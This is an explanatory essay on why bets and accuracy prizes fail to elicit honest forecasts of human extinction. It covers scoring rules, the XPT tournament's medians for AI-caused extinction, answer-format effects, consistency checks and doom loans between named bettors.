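# How to elicit honest forecasts of human extinction when no winner could be paid

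## Why bets and accuracy prizes fail when the event is extinction

An extinction question asks for the probability that humanity dies out, or nearly so, by a stated date such as 2100. Governments and charitable funders want answers because they have to divide limited money among threats such as artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that halving a 1-in-1,000 threat is worth more than halving a 1-in-100,000 threat. The first removes a hundred times as much risk, so a funder who cannot tell which one she faces can hardly plan.

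Past frequencies can't provide the probability of human extinction, so the estimate has to come from people's judgement. The standard way to get careful, honest judgements is to pay people for accuracy, through a bet, a prediction market or a prize. None of these works for extinction, because nobody can pay a forecaster who correctly predicts it. An ordinary accuracy prize also pays the most for a forecast of zero, so offering one may produce a poorer estimate than offering nothing.

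### An accuracy prize for an ordinary event

A forecaster who believes that rain tomorrow has probability p can report a different probability, q. Economists call a payment rule incentive-compatible if she expects to earn the most by reporting what she believes. A proper scoring rule is a formula with that property. It scores the reported probability against the outcome, and her expected score is best when she reports p.

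The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.3 scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She has no influence over the first part, and the second part vanishes only when she reports q = p.

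In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) paid experimental subjects $100 minus $100 times the score. A subject who reported a probability of ¾ earned $93.75 if the event happened and $43.75 if it did not. Under the same terms, a forecaster who believes rain has a 10 percent chance expects $91 if she says 10 percent and $90 if she says either zero or 20 percent, so she has a small incentive to report what she believes.

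Proper scoring rules make honesty the best strategy only for a forecaster who values every dollar equally. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, show that under all the common proper scoring rules, a risk-averse forecaster does better by moving her report toward one half, where the payment is the same whether or not the event happens. For an unlikely event, that means overstating the probability.

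### The same prize for extinction

Now change the question to extinction by 2100 and leave the prize as it was. If humanity dies out, no one pays and no one collects, so the first term of the expected penalty disappears from the forecaster's reckoning. What remains is

(1 − p)q².

Suppose a prize pays $100 × (1 − q²) if humanity survives, where q is the reported probability of extinction. Forecasters then expect the most money from reporting zero, whatever they believe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent expects $90 from reporting zero and $89.10 from reporting honestly. At 50 percent, the figures are $50 and $37.50, and at 1 percent the difference is about a penny. Honesty therefore costs pessimists far more than optimists. Pessimists also expect less from taking part at all, which gives them a reason to stay away.

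Switching to the logarithmic score does not help. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen takes an infinite penalty. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, note that experimenters have to cap this penalty, after which the rule is no longer strictly proper. Karger and colleagues prefer logarithmic scores for tournaments on existential risk because they are more sensitive at low probabilities and a forecaster never recovers from a wrong "impossible". That is a sound reason for questions that someone can score, but if a forecaster wrongly calls extinction impossible, no one will be left to take the penalty. For a forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is p and reports q, the expected penalty from the outcomes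 in which people survive is −(1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is zero when q is zero.

Every proper scoring rule fails when the event is extinction, because the forecaster can be paid only if humanity survives, and that payment falls as the risk she reports rises. Armantier and Treich use a standard characterisation in which each proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event comes from some convex function g. If the event does not happen, the payment changes with the reported probability q at the rate −q·g″(q), which is negative for any q above zero.

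A market ticket that pays $100 if humanity is extinct by 2100 is worthless to buyers, whether they think extinction is unlikely or nearly certain, because no one would be alive to collect. A price close to zero is therefore compatible with any belief about the risk.

### Odds mix belief with the value of money

These cases reflect a more general problem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti founded the modern theory of subjective probability by defining a person's probabilities in terms of the choices she would make, such as which bets she would accept. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that such definitions rest on a tacit convention that a given prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. When the prize's value does depend on the event, economists call her utility state-dependent.

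Let an extra dollar be worth k times as much to her if the event happens as it is if the event does not happen. She is then indifferent to a small bet on the event at odds of

k × p/(1 − p).

A forecaster who believes an event has a 10 percent chance of happening puts the odds at 1 to 9. If money would be worth as much to her after the event as without it, she bets at those odds, and an observer can infer her belief correctly. If money would be worth half as much after the event, she bets at 1 to 18, and the observer infers about 5 percent. A householder with the same belief about a fire would need money badly afterward. If it would be worth three times as much to her then, she bets at 1 to 3, and the observer infers 25 percent. Money would be worth nothing to a forecaster after extinction, so she bets at odds of zero whatever her belief, unless she is certain extinction will happen.

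Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, reaches the same conclusion for risk-averse players of a game. The probabilities their bets reveal are products of subjective probabilities and relative marginal utilities for money, and an observer who sees only the product cannot recover the factors. Odds of 1 to 99 fit either a belief of 1 percent with k equal to 1 or a belief of 50 percent with k equal to 1/99.

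Forecasts can be distorted when the forecaster has what Kadane and Winkler (1988) called a stake, meaning that the event would make them richer or poorer apart from any prize. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares three procedures for eliciting probabilities. Scoring rules and promissory notes (tickets that pay a fixed sum if the event happens) can distort the answers of people who do not value every dollar equally, even if they have no stake. A choice between lotteries elicits honest answers from such people, provided they have no stake.

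The lottery is thus the most robust of the three, but it also fails for extinction. Suppose a forecaster can choose between $100 if humanity dies out by 2100 and a ticket with a 1 percent chance of $100, both settled in 2101. She should take the ticket even if she thinks extinction is 99 percent likely, because the first option can never pay her.

As Armantier and Treich summarise it, *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (Karni and Safra, 1995) proved that no method that infers beliefs from the rates at which people trade one payoff for another can be unbiased when the experimenter does not observe their stakes in the event, even if she knows their utility function and can run several experiments. Later papers offer partial solutions. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) gives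 two kinds of procedure for people with hidden stakes, one of which first infers the stakes from the person's other choices. *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (Karni, 1999) gives a design for people who value money differently in different circumstances.

Neither line of work solves the problem with bets on extinction that are settled afterwards. If payments are worthless to a forecaster once extinction has happened, she ranks her options only by what they bring her if it doesn't happen. Her probability of extinction, p, doesn't affect that ranking, so we can't infer p from her choices.

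A bet on one's own death differs from a bet on extinction because the bettor's heirs can survive to spend the winnings. People buy life insurance because they care what happens to their families, so money paid out at their death has value to them, and may well be worth more to them than money paid while they are alive. The premium a parent will pay is a distorted guide to what she believes about her own health, but it does change with that belief.

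### Whether people actually respond this way

Armantier and Treich tested a mild version of this problem on real people. In 2009, they recruited 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou to judge the probability of 30 events involving two ten-sided dice. Most groups earned up to 4,000 CFA francs (roughly $9) under the quadratic rule, which bases payment on the Brier score. Two groups also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened, which made an extra franc worth less to them in that case.

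Reports fell, as theory predicts, and fell further with the larger bonus. But they fell less than the theory implied, and for the least likely events there was no obvious difference. Losing a bonus of a few dollars is very different from facing extinction, so the experiment gives little evidence about the size of the effect for extinction forecasts. It does suggest that not all paid forecasters would lower their reports to zero. An organiser who ran such a prize would get a mix of honest and lowered forecasts and couldn't tell which were which.

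Another group in the experiment received a flat fee and only imagined the payments. Their answers were less biased than the paid group's but noisier. This is a reasonable argument for simply asking people what they believe. However, Lehmann (2025) observes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that working out what one believes takes effort, and an unpaid respondent has no financial reason to make it.

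### Four separate obstacles

Extinction forecasts are hard to reward partly because no one would be left to collect. Three other problems are often confused with this one, and they distort answers differently.

One problem is the long wait for payment. At a 3 percent discount rate, $100 payable in 74 years is worth about $11 today, and many forecasters will not live to receive it. The delay weakens the incentive but does not bias it, because it shrinks the reward for a correct "yes" and a correct "no" alike. Lehmann makes a similar point about checks that are unlikely to happen. If an organiser asks which of ten studies would replicate, and there is only some chance that anyone will repeat even one of them, honest answers still pay best, since multiplying a proper score by a constant leaves it proper. With extinction, however, the chance of payment depends on whether the event occurs, which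 is what the forecaster is estimating.

Accuracy prizes also give forecasters little incentive to report very small probabilities honestly, even for events that everyone would survive. On a $100 Brier prize, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1 in 1,000 but reports zero loses, on average, a hundredth of a cent.

A forecaster may also have motives outside the prize, such as protecting her reputation or influencing what a government does with her number. Lehmann treats the adviser who wants to sway the decision as a different problem from the respondent who cares only about her reward, and one that needs different mechanisms. Karger and colleagues conjecture that people who see extinction as imminent will be the most willing to overstate the risk and to insist that the overstatement is their true belief. Armantier and Treich remark that most prizes for prediction are small compared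 with what a forecaster may have at stake in the stock market or the future of her industry, and those interests could as easily lead her to understate the risk.

A forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is 10 percent but reports 20 percent loses only one dollar in expectation on a $100 Brier prize. If she thinks a higher published figure might shift policy, she will probably accept that loss. This problem would remain even if she could be paid after an extinction.

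### Where extinction sits among unverifiable questions

Lehmann's review sorts the situations in which an organiser cannot immediately check a report into four classes, according to who can observe the truth and when:

- Only the respondent can ever observe it, as when a patient in a drug trial reports whether she drank alcohol. Lehmann also puts very long-range forecasts here, because the organiser may not live to see the outcome.
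- The organiser will observe it later, as with next quarter's demand for a product. Proper scoring rules work well in this case.
- The respondent observed it in the past and no one can observe it now, as when a witness describes a crime.
- The truth may come out, but in one of the possible outcomes the reward is then worthless.

Extinction belongs to the last class. Lehmann's main example of that class is a company's bankruptcy, and another is a catastrophic pandemic. In the bankruptcy example, a manager asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. The employee gets nothing if the firm fails, so she does best to report zero. The manager can easily fix this by depositing the prize with a bank, which can still pay after the firm is gone. This fix doesn't work for extinction because no third party would outlast humanity.

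An organiser can change when the payment is made, which event she scores, or what she compares the report with. A post on the economics site Econlib (2012) sketched the change of timing. The pessimist takes $1 today and keeps it if she is right. If the world is still in order twelve years later, she repays perhaps $2, or $4 if she can offer no collateral. She can spend the dollar while it is still worth something, which is the principle behind doom loans.

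An organiser can instead score forecasts of a different event, such as a smaller catastrophe or a development due within a few years. She can then pay out on the Brier score whether or not the event happens, because people will still be alive. But someone has to argue from that event to extinction, and no prize rewards that step. The remaining option is to compare each forecaster's report with other forecasters' reports, which the organiser can do within days and without knowing any outcome. She is then paying for agreement, and as Karger and colleagues concede, forecasters can agree because they share a mistake.

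## Wording the question, choosing the scale and checking consistency

Before deciding how to pay forecasters, an organiser has to settle what counts as extinction, by what date and from what cause, and whether people should answer in percentages or odds. The answer format may matter a lot. In one survey, the median estimate was 750,000 times lower with a different format.

That survey accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022. The superforecaster medians that people now quote most often come from the tournament, so it matters who gave those forecasts and exactly what they were asked.

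### Who answered in the XPT

The XPT's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records on short-range questions, and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, biological threats, climate change and nuclear war. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) gives these group sizes, but some summaries swap them. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in her introduction, but her table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

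Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the recruitment in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute wrote to people in academic laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked its own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them were experts and in what fields. Karger calls the result a convenience sample of people willing to give four months to the project. According to the tournament's full report, about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats extinction as one of the world's most important problems, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

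Participants first forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised. The institute set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030. For later dates, it paid people for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The published medians are mainly the participants' own beliefs, and nobody paid them for those.

The extinction question asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by a given year. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humans within five years. Hadshar reports these medians for AI:

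| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. Their estimates for catastrophe were 20 and 9 percent.

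### What selection and dropout do to the medians

A commenter on the institute's announcement argues that joining the XPT was a far stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already spends free time on tournaments. The experts who joined may therefore be unusually open to odd ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. That would raise their median forecast, as would the ties to effective altruism. This is plausible, but the commenter had no data on the participants' personalities and proposed testing them.

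A much larger survey gives some reason to doubt that enthusiasm fully explains the high estimates. In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers who had published in six leading venues, without mentioning risk in the invitation, according to its 2025 *FAQ* on the survey. The 2,778 who replied gave a median of at least 5 percent for human extinction or something similarly bad. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5 percent, so high estimates don't come only from people who work on AI risk. But the survey covered a broader outcome than the XPT did, so its result doesn't confirm the XPT experts' estimate of 3 percent.

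Experts dropped out far more often than superforecasters. Of the 89 superforecasters, 72 completed all four stages, a loss of 19 percent, while only 39 of the 80 experts did, a loss of 51 percent. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this was a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but a small one for the overall medians. The table above partly supports him, because 88 superforecasters count toward the AI medians even though only 72 finished. The institute evidently kept the forecasts of people who left, so some answers date from earlier stages.

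The effect of losing these participants depends on how they would have changed their forecasts. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6 percent in the private first stage to 3 percent at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. If the experts who left would also have lowered their forecasts, the published 3 percent is somewhat high. Karger thinks they would not have changed them much. Only 29 AI experts answered, so a few people could shift that median in either direction.

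The tournament did little to settle which of the two groups is closer to the truth. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of paid argument did not materially change either group's views. Short-range accuracy doesn't settle the question either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between it and beliefs about existential risk.

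### What counts as extinction, and by when

At the XPT's extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors out of eight billion people, 99.99994 percent have died. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris's post, suspects that many XPT forecasters were picturing losses of 99 to 99.99 percent. Losses on that scale would be a disaster, but they would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive, far above the threshold. If Grilo is right, the XPT's median forecasts for extinction are too high. As an easy fix, he suggests asking about several levels of loss between 10 percent and near-total, so that forecasters have to say how much less likely each level is than the one before.

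AI Impacts instead asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", because it wanted to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. It concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction, and some respondents wrote in that they had other outcomes in mind. A reader who quotes the figure as a risk of extinction overstates what the researchers said. The same is true of anyone who quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's well-known 10 percent for AI that way. Ord estimated the chance that humanity's long-term potential would be destroyed by 2120, which Hadshar notes is a strictly broader event with a later deadline.

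A question about causes must also state whether an extinction counts only under its main cause or can count under several. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a pathogen that kills everyone. One forecaster will attribute the extinction to AI and another to biological weapons, so their probabilities for "extinction caused by AI" will differ even if they agree on how likely each scenario is.

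An organiser can fix the year and ask for a probability, or fix the probability and ask for the year by which the event reaches it. Given enough points, the two forms describe the same curve. But the AI researchers who answered *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) didn't treat them as equivalent on any of the survey's prediction questions, and neither did people in the pilot studies. The survey team averaged the two sets of answers, which was a reasonable way to produce a single curve, although an average of two distorted answers may be no more accurate than the better one. For extinction, the fixed-year form is easier to compare with published estimates, because nearly all of them use it.

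### Percentages or odds

Alongside the tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, about human extinction. They answered in percentages, and their median forecasts for extinction by 2100 were 5 percent from any cause and 2 percent from AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

The institute then surveyed the same pool of respondents again with a different form. It listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, lower than the first answers by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

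The second number doesn't establish what the public really believes, because the format and the examples changed together and people were also answering for a second time. The list of examples ran down to 1 in 10 million, and many of them could have acted as anchors, which is what psychologists call numbers that pull estimates toward themselves. The institute later cut the lowest examples from the list, and Karger says several respondents then chose the lowest number that remained. Such a person may be badly calibrated or may only want to convey that the risk is very small, but in either case 1 in 15 million doesn't measure a belief they already held.

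But percentages can anchor forecasters too. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement points out that most percentages people see in daily life are between 5 and 95, while odds usually appear with lotteries. A 0.1 percent chance of extinction sounds low, but the same chance written as 1 in 1,000 sounds high. Karger's example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she leaned toward optimism about the risk of extinction from AI and then put the chance at perhaps 15 percent.

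Another commenter proposed an experiment to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the answer format. One group would answer in percentages after seeing examples with tiny probabilities, such as 0.0003 percent for lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing ordinary examples, such as a die landing on five or the 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car crash. If the examples matter more than the format, the first group will give lower estimates.

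The medians also don't show how much each person's answer changed. If slightly more than half of a sample say 5 percent and the rest say practically zero, the median is 5 percent. If a few people then switch to practically zero, the median drops to practically zero, although nearly everyone gave the same answer as before. Anyone repeating the experiment should publish each person's pair of answers.

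The obvious next step is to try both forms on superforecasters and experts, which the institute had not done by September 2024. In 2025 AI Impacts knew of only one observation of the effect. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts had already thought the questions through and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed, but replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink a lot and still be large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI a thousandfold and the AI experts' ten-thousandfold, the medians would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, and few governments would base policy on risks that low.

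AI Impacts gives three reasons to think that researchers who write 5 percent don't mean something minuscule. First, someone who believed 0.0001 percent but felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably enter 0 or 1. Second, many respondents gave 10 percent or more, and it would be odd if all of them had meant a tiny number. Third, people who have thought a great deal about the social impacts of advanced AI ought to have come across other rare events and corrected themselves, yet their estimates are similar or slightly higher. The third argument seems the best, although people who think the risk is real are also more likely to keep thinking about it. The public survey weakens the first argument, because the same sample gave a median of 5 percent and later a median of 1 in 15 million.

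Examples can improve an answer as well as bias it. In the podcast, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. This is only one person answering one question, but it suggests a test worth running: an organiser can try each format on events whose frequency she knows and see which gives better answers. Karger reported early signs, from a few hundred people, that the format affects accuracy for rare events.

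Until someone has run these tests on experts, an organiser should assign formats at random and publish each format's results separately. Percentages probably inflate the answers of people who think extinction very unlikely, and a list of extremely rare examples probably lowers everyone's answers. A commenter on Morris's post suggests a form without examples, in which the respondent first picks an order of magnitude (between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on) and then narrows it down. Respondents would see the ranges containing 1 in 50 and 1 in 50,000 in the same list, though the point where the list stops may also anchor their answers.

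### Why scoring rules barely reward precision here

Just as an accuracy prize barely penalises rounding a tiny probability down to zero, it barely penalises inflating one tenfold. Take a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.1 percent chance and reports 1 percent. Her expected Brier penalty for the error is

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081.

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is 0.1 percent but reports 1 percent loses an expected eight-tenths of a cent on a $100 prize. The expected loss depends on the difference between the two probabilities, not their ratio, so she would lose the same amount by reporting 50.9 percent when she believes 50 percent.

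The logarithmic score puts the expected cost of reporting q on a belief of p at

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which comes to about 0.0067 for p = 0.001 and q = 0.01. Setting that beside 0.000081 would be misleading, because the two scores use different units. A fairer comparison stays within one rule. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 50.9 percent for 50 costs about 0.00016, so the tenfold error near zero costs some 42 times as much as an error of the same width in the middle. It also treats the two directions differently. A forecaster who believes 1 percent and reports 0.1 loses about 0.014, twice as much as one who errs the other way. For rare disasters that is a welcome feature.

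Even so, the money at stake is small. If the organiser pays $100 per unit of logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.1 percent but reports 1 percent loses an expected 67 cents. The choice of rule also affects which forecasters rank highest. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared many proper rules on forecasts of world events and found that conclusions varied greatly depending on the rule. An organiser who uses scores on resolvable questions to decide whose extinction forecasts to trust should choose the rule before seeing the results.

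The scarcity of events also makes it hard to tell which forecasters are more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1 percent to each of 100 independent events, another gives each 1 percent, and none of them happens. The probability of that outcome is 90 percent under the first forecast and 37 percent under the second, a ratio of only about 2.5 to 1. With 500 events and no occurrence, the probabilities are 61 percent and 0.7 percent, which is decisive, but hardly anyone has answered 500 comparable questions about rare events.

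According to Morris, some advocates of precaution would therefore treat a forecast of 0.000001 percent as 0.001 percent unless forecasters can show that they can tell the difference. Morris replies that whether they can is an empirical question, and she proposes testing whether top forecasters contradict themselves when they judge such tiny probabilities.

### Checks that need no outcome

A forecaster's probabilities should be consistent with one another, and an organiser can check this on the day she receives them. Karger and colleagues consider such checks especially valuable when outcomes can't provide feedback and even careful judges are erratic, as is the case for events with probabilities near zero.

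Three consistency checks suit extinction questions. First, the probability of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the probability by 2050, because the later deadline includes the earlier one. Second, extinction from AI can't be more likely than extinction from any cause, and if each extinction counts under one main cause, the probabilities for the separate causes can't add up to more than the total. Third, the probability that humanity dies out and the probability that it survives must add up to 100 percent. A forecaster who fails any of these checks has either given at least one number she doesn't believe or hasn't thought about what she believes.

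The first column of answers below fails all of them. The question set counts each extinction under its main cause.

| Event | Her answer | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 3% | 3% | 0.8% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| An engineered pathogen does by 2100 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear war does by 2100 | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 4% | 5.5% | 2% |
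| Humanity survives past 2100 | 98% | 94.5% | 98% |

Her figure for AI falls when the deadline is extended by fifty years. Her figures for the three causes for 2100 add up to 4.5 percent, more than her 4 percent for all causes, and her figures for extinction and survival add up to 102 percent. The first repair keeps her figures for the separate causes and raises her other extinction figures to match. The second keeps her 98 percent for survival and lowers her extinction figures. Both results are consistent, but the first has nearly three times the risk of the second. Only she can say which is closer to what she thinks, so the organiser should ask her to resolve the contradiction rather than fix it by formula.

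Real respondents make errors of this kind. AI Impacts split its 2023 respondents at random between three wordings. The median was 5 percent in the group asked how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and 10 percent in the group asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause it. Losing control of AI is one way for AI advances to end humanity, so the second figure shouldn't be higher than the first. Because people favour round numbers, a modest shift in opinion may have moved the median from 5 to 10. Still, naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome more believable. Karger and colleagues cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler for the general pattern that people give a set of outcomes a lower probability than the outcomes that make it up. They may, for example, rate war somewhere in the world as less likely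 than war in one particular region.

The XPT medians have a gap in the opposite direction. For extinction by 2100, Hadshar lists the superforecasters' medians as 0.38 percent for AI, 0.074 percent for nuclear war, 0.012 percent for pathogens and 0.0043 percent for natural causes other than disease. These add up to 0.47 percent, but the median was 1 percent when the institute asked about extinction from any cause. Taken at face value, the difference of 0.53 percentage points would make unlisted causes a bigger threat than AI.

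A mismatch between a group's median for total extinction risk and the sum of its medians for each cause shouldn't be taken at face value, because medians don't add. If three forecasters each give 3 percent to a different cause and zero to the other two, each is consistent and puts the total at 3 percent, but the median for each cause is zero. Checking that the parts add up to the total is therefore a test of one person's answers, since a group's medians can fail it without anyone having made a mistake.

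Consistent answers can still imply something the forecaster hasn't noticed. The superforecasters' medians for AI extinction rise with each date, as they should. Spread over the years, they imply a yearly risk more than a hundred times higher between 2030 and 2050 than before 2030, and almost five times higher again after 2050. The AI experts' medians imply a yearly risk that peaks between 2030 and 2050 and then declines. An organiser could show each forecaster the yearly risks her answers imply and ask whether she meant them. A commenter on Morris's post proposes the same for causes. Someone who gives 1 percent to all biological threats and 0.8 percent to natural pandemics should be told that she is attributing 80 percent of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and be allowed to change her answer.

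Forecasts can be consistent and still wrong. A forecaster who divided every extinction probability by a thousand, and raised survival to match, would still pass all these checks, so an organiser can't use them to learn whether percentages or odds gave the truer answer. She would also pass if she deliberately exaggerated every extinction probability by the same factor. Paying for consistency would mostly teach people to pick one number and calculate the others from it. A forecaster who answers zero for every cause and every date also passes every check, and an ordinary accuracy prize pays her to answer that way.

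## Paying the pessimist first: loans repaid if the world survives

In a doom loan, an optimist pays a pessimist now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum on an agreed date if the world still exists. These are the cash flows of an ordinary loan. The essay *Loans are bets on doom* gives the example of receiving $100 now and repaying $200 in ten years, which is equivalent to borrowing $100 at 7.18 percent a year with all the interest deferred to the end. Banks offer a similar product, the balloon loan, in which the borrower repays the principal in one lump on the last day. People take out such loans for many reasons, most of them unrelated to the end of the world, so anyone inferring a belief from a doom loan has to separate it from those other reasons.

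### The belief at which the loan pays

Let L be the sum the pessimist receives, R the sum she owes after T years, and p her probability that the world ends first. Let r be the yearly rate at which she would swap money now for money later if she were sure to survive. In today's money, the repayment costs her R/(1 + r)^T, and she expects to make it with probability 1 − p. She gains if

L > (1 − p)R/(1 + r)^T,

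which rearranges to

p > 1 − L(1 + r)^T/R.

Suppose she borrows $100 for four years and r is 2 percent. If she must repay $120 at the end, she gains if she puts the chance of doom above about 10 percent. That threshold rises to 46 percent if she must repay $200, and to 89 percent if she must repay $1,000.

A lender who would otherwise have spent the money gains if his own probability of extinction is below the same threshold. When two people sign the $200 contract, an observer therefore learns only that the borrower puts that probability above 46 percent and the lender puts it below. Their beliefs could be 47 and 45 percent, or 99 percent and one in a billion. To find out what either of them thinks, an organiser would have to offer a series of contracts and see where they stop accepting.

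Even these loose bounds can fail. Suppose a bank will also lend to her at the rate r. She wouldn't have to repay the bank after extinction either, so she should take whichever loan has the smaller repayment, whatever her p. A lender who would otherwise have bought shares can ignore p too. Extinction would wipe out the shares along with the loan, so he only needs R to beat the stock market in the futures where he survives, however likely he thinks those are. An observer can infer something about p from the loan only if the borrower can't get the money more cheaply elsewhere and uses it before the due date, and the observer also has to know how impatient she is.

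### The loans people have made

The best-known doom loan is between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Caplan announced it in January 2017. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their own control to end the world, although he would probably be unable to collect.

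With T = 13, the break-even belief is about 35 percent if r is 2 percent and about zero if r is 5.5 percent, because $100 invested at 5.5 percent would double by 2030. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent, and he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

In a comment on the announcement of the bet, Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match and one on the US presidential election, while Caplan kept winning. He asked to bet on the end of the world to turn Caplan's winning streak to humanity's advantage, and he stressed that the bet was not necessarily a strong statement of what he believed. He added that the world lasting until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for.

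*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a much larger loan, made in 2024. Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. In return, Greg Colbourn, who supports the group, agreed to pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn had said that human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90 percent chance of bringing doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at 1 in 10 million a year.

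Two more loans to Colbourn followed. bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, reports giving $5,000 to PauseAI US in exchange for two payments, both conditional on more than a billion humans being alive. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, paid Colbourn $250 in return for $500 later, on the same terms and deadline as the 2017 bet. Caplan considers this a much better deal because his money will double in under four years instead of thirteen. He adds that AI has advanced faster than most people expected, so pessimists ought to think he is now even more likely to lose.

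The table gives the terms, with all repayments adjusted for inflation. The last two columns show the probability of doom above which the borrower gains.

| Loan | Paid at the start | Repaid if the world survives | Real interest per year | Threshold if r is 2% | Threshold if r is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan to Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 on 1 January 2030 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo to Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% | 46% | 40% |
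| bruce to Colbourn, 2025 | $5,000 | $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028 | 21% | 30–53% | 26–46% |
| Caplan to Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 on 1 January 2030 | over 19% | about 46% | about 40% |

The third loan has a range because it has two due dates. At an interest rate of 2 percent, if Colbourn expected doom before July 2026 or not at all, he would need to put its probability at 30 percent to gain. If he expected it only after the July 2026 payment, he would need 53 percent.

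Grilo's loan shows how loose the bounds are. He expected his investments to return 5 percent a year after inflation, so the loan made sense to him only if he thought full repayment was at least 60 percent likely. An observer can infer from the contract that he put the probability of doom below 40 percent, but his actual estimate for the period was about a million times lower.

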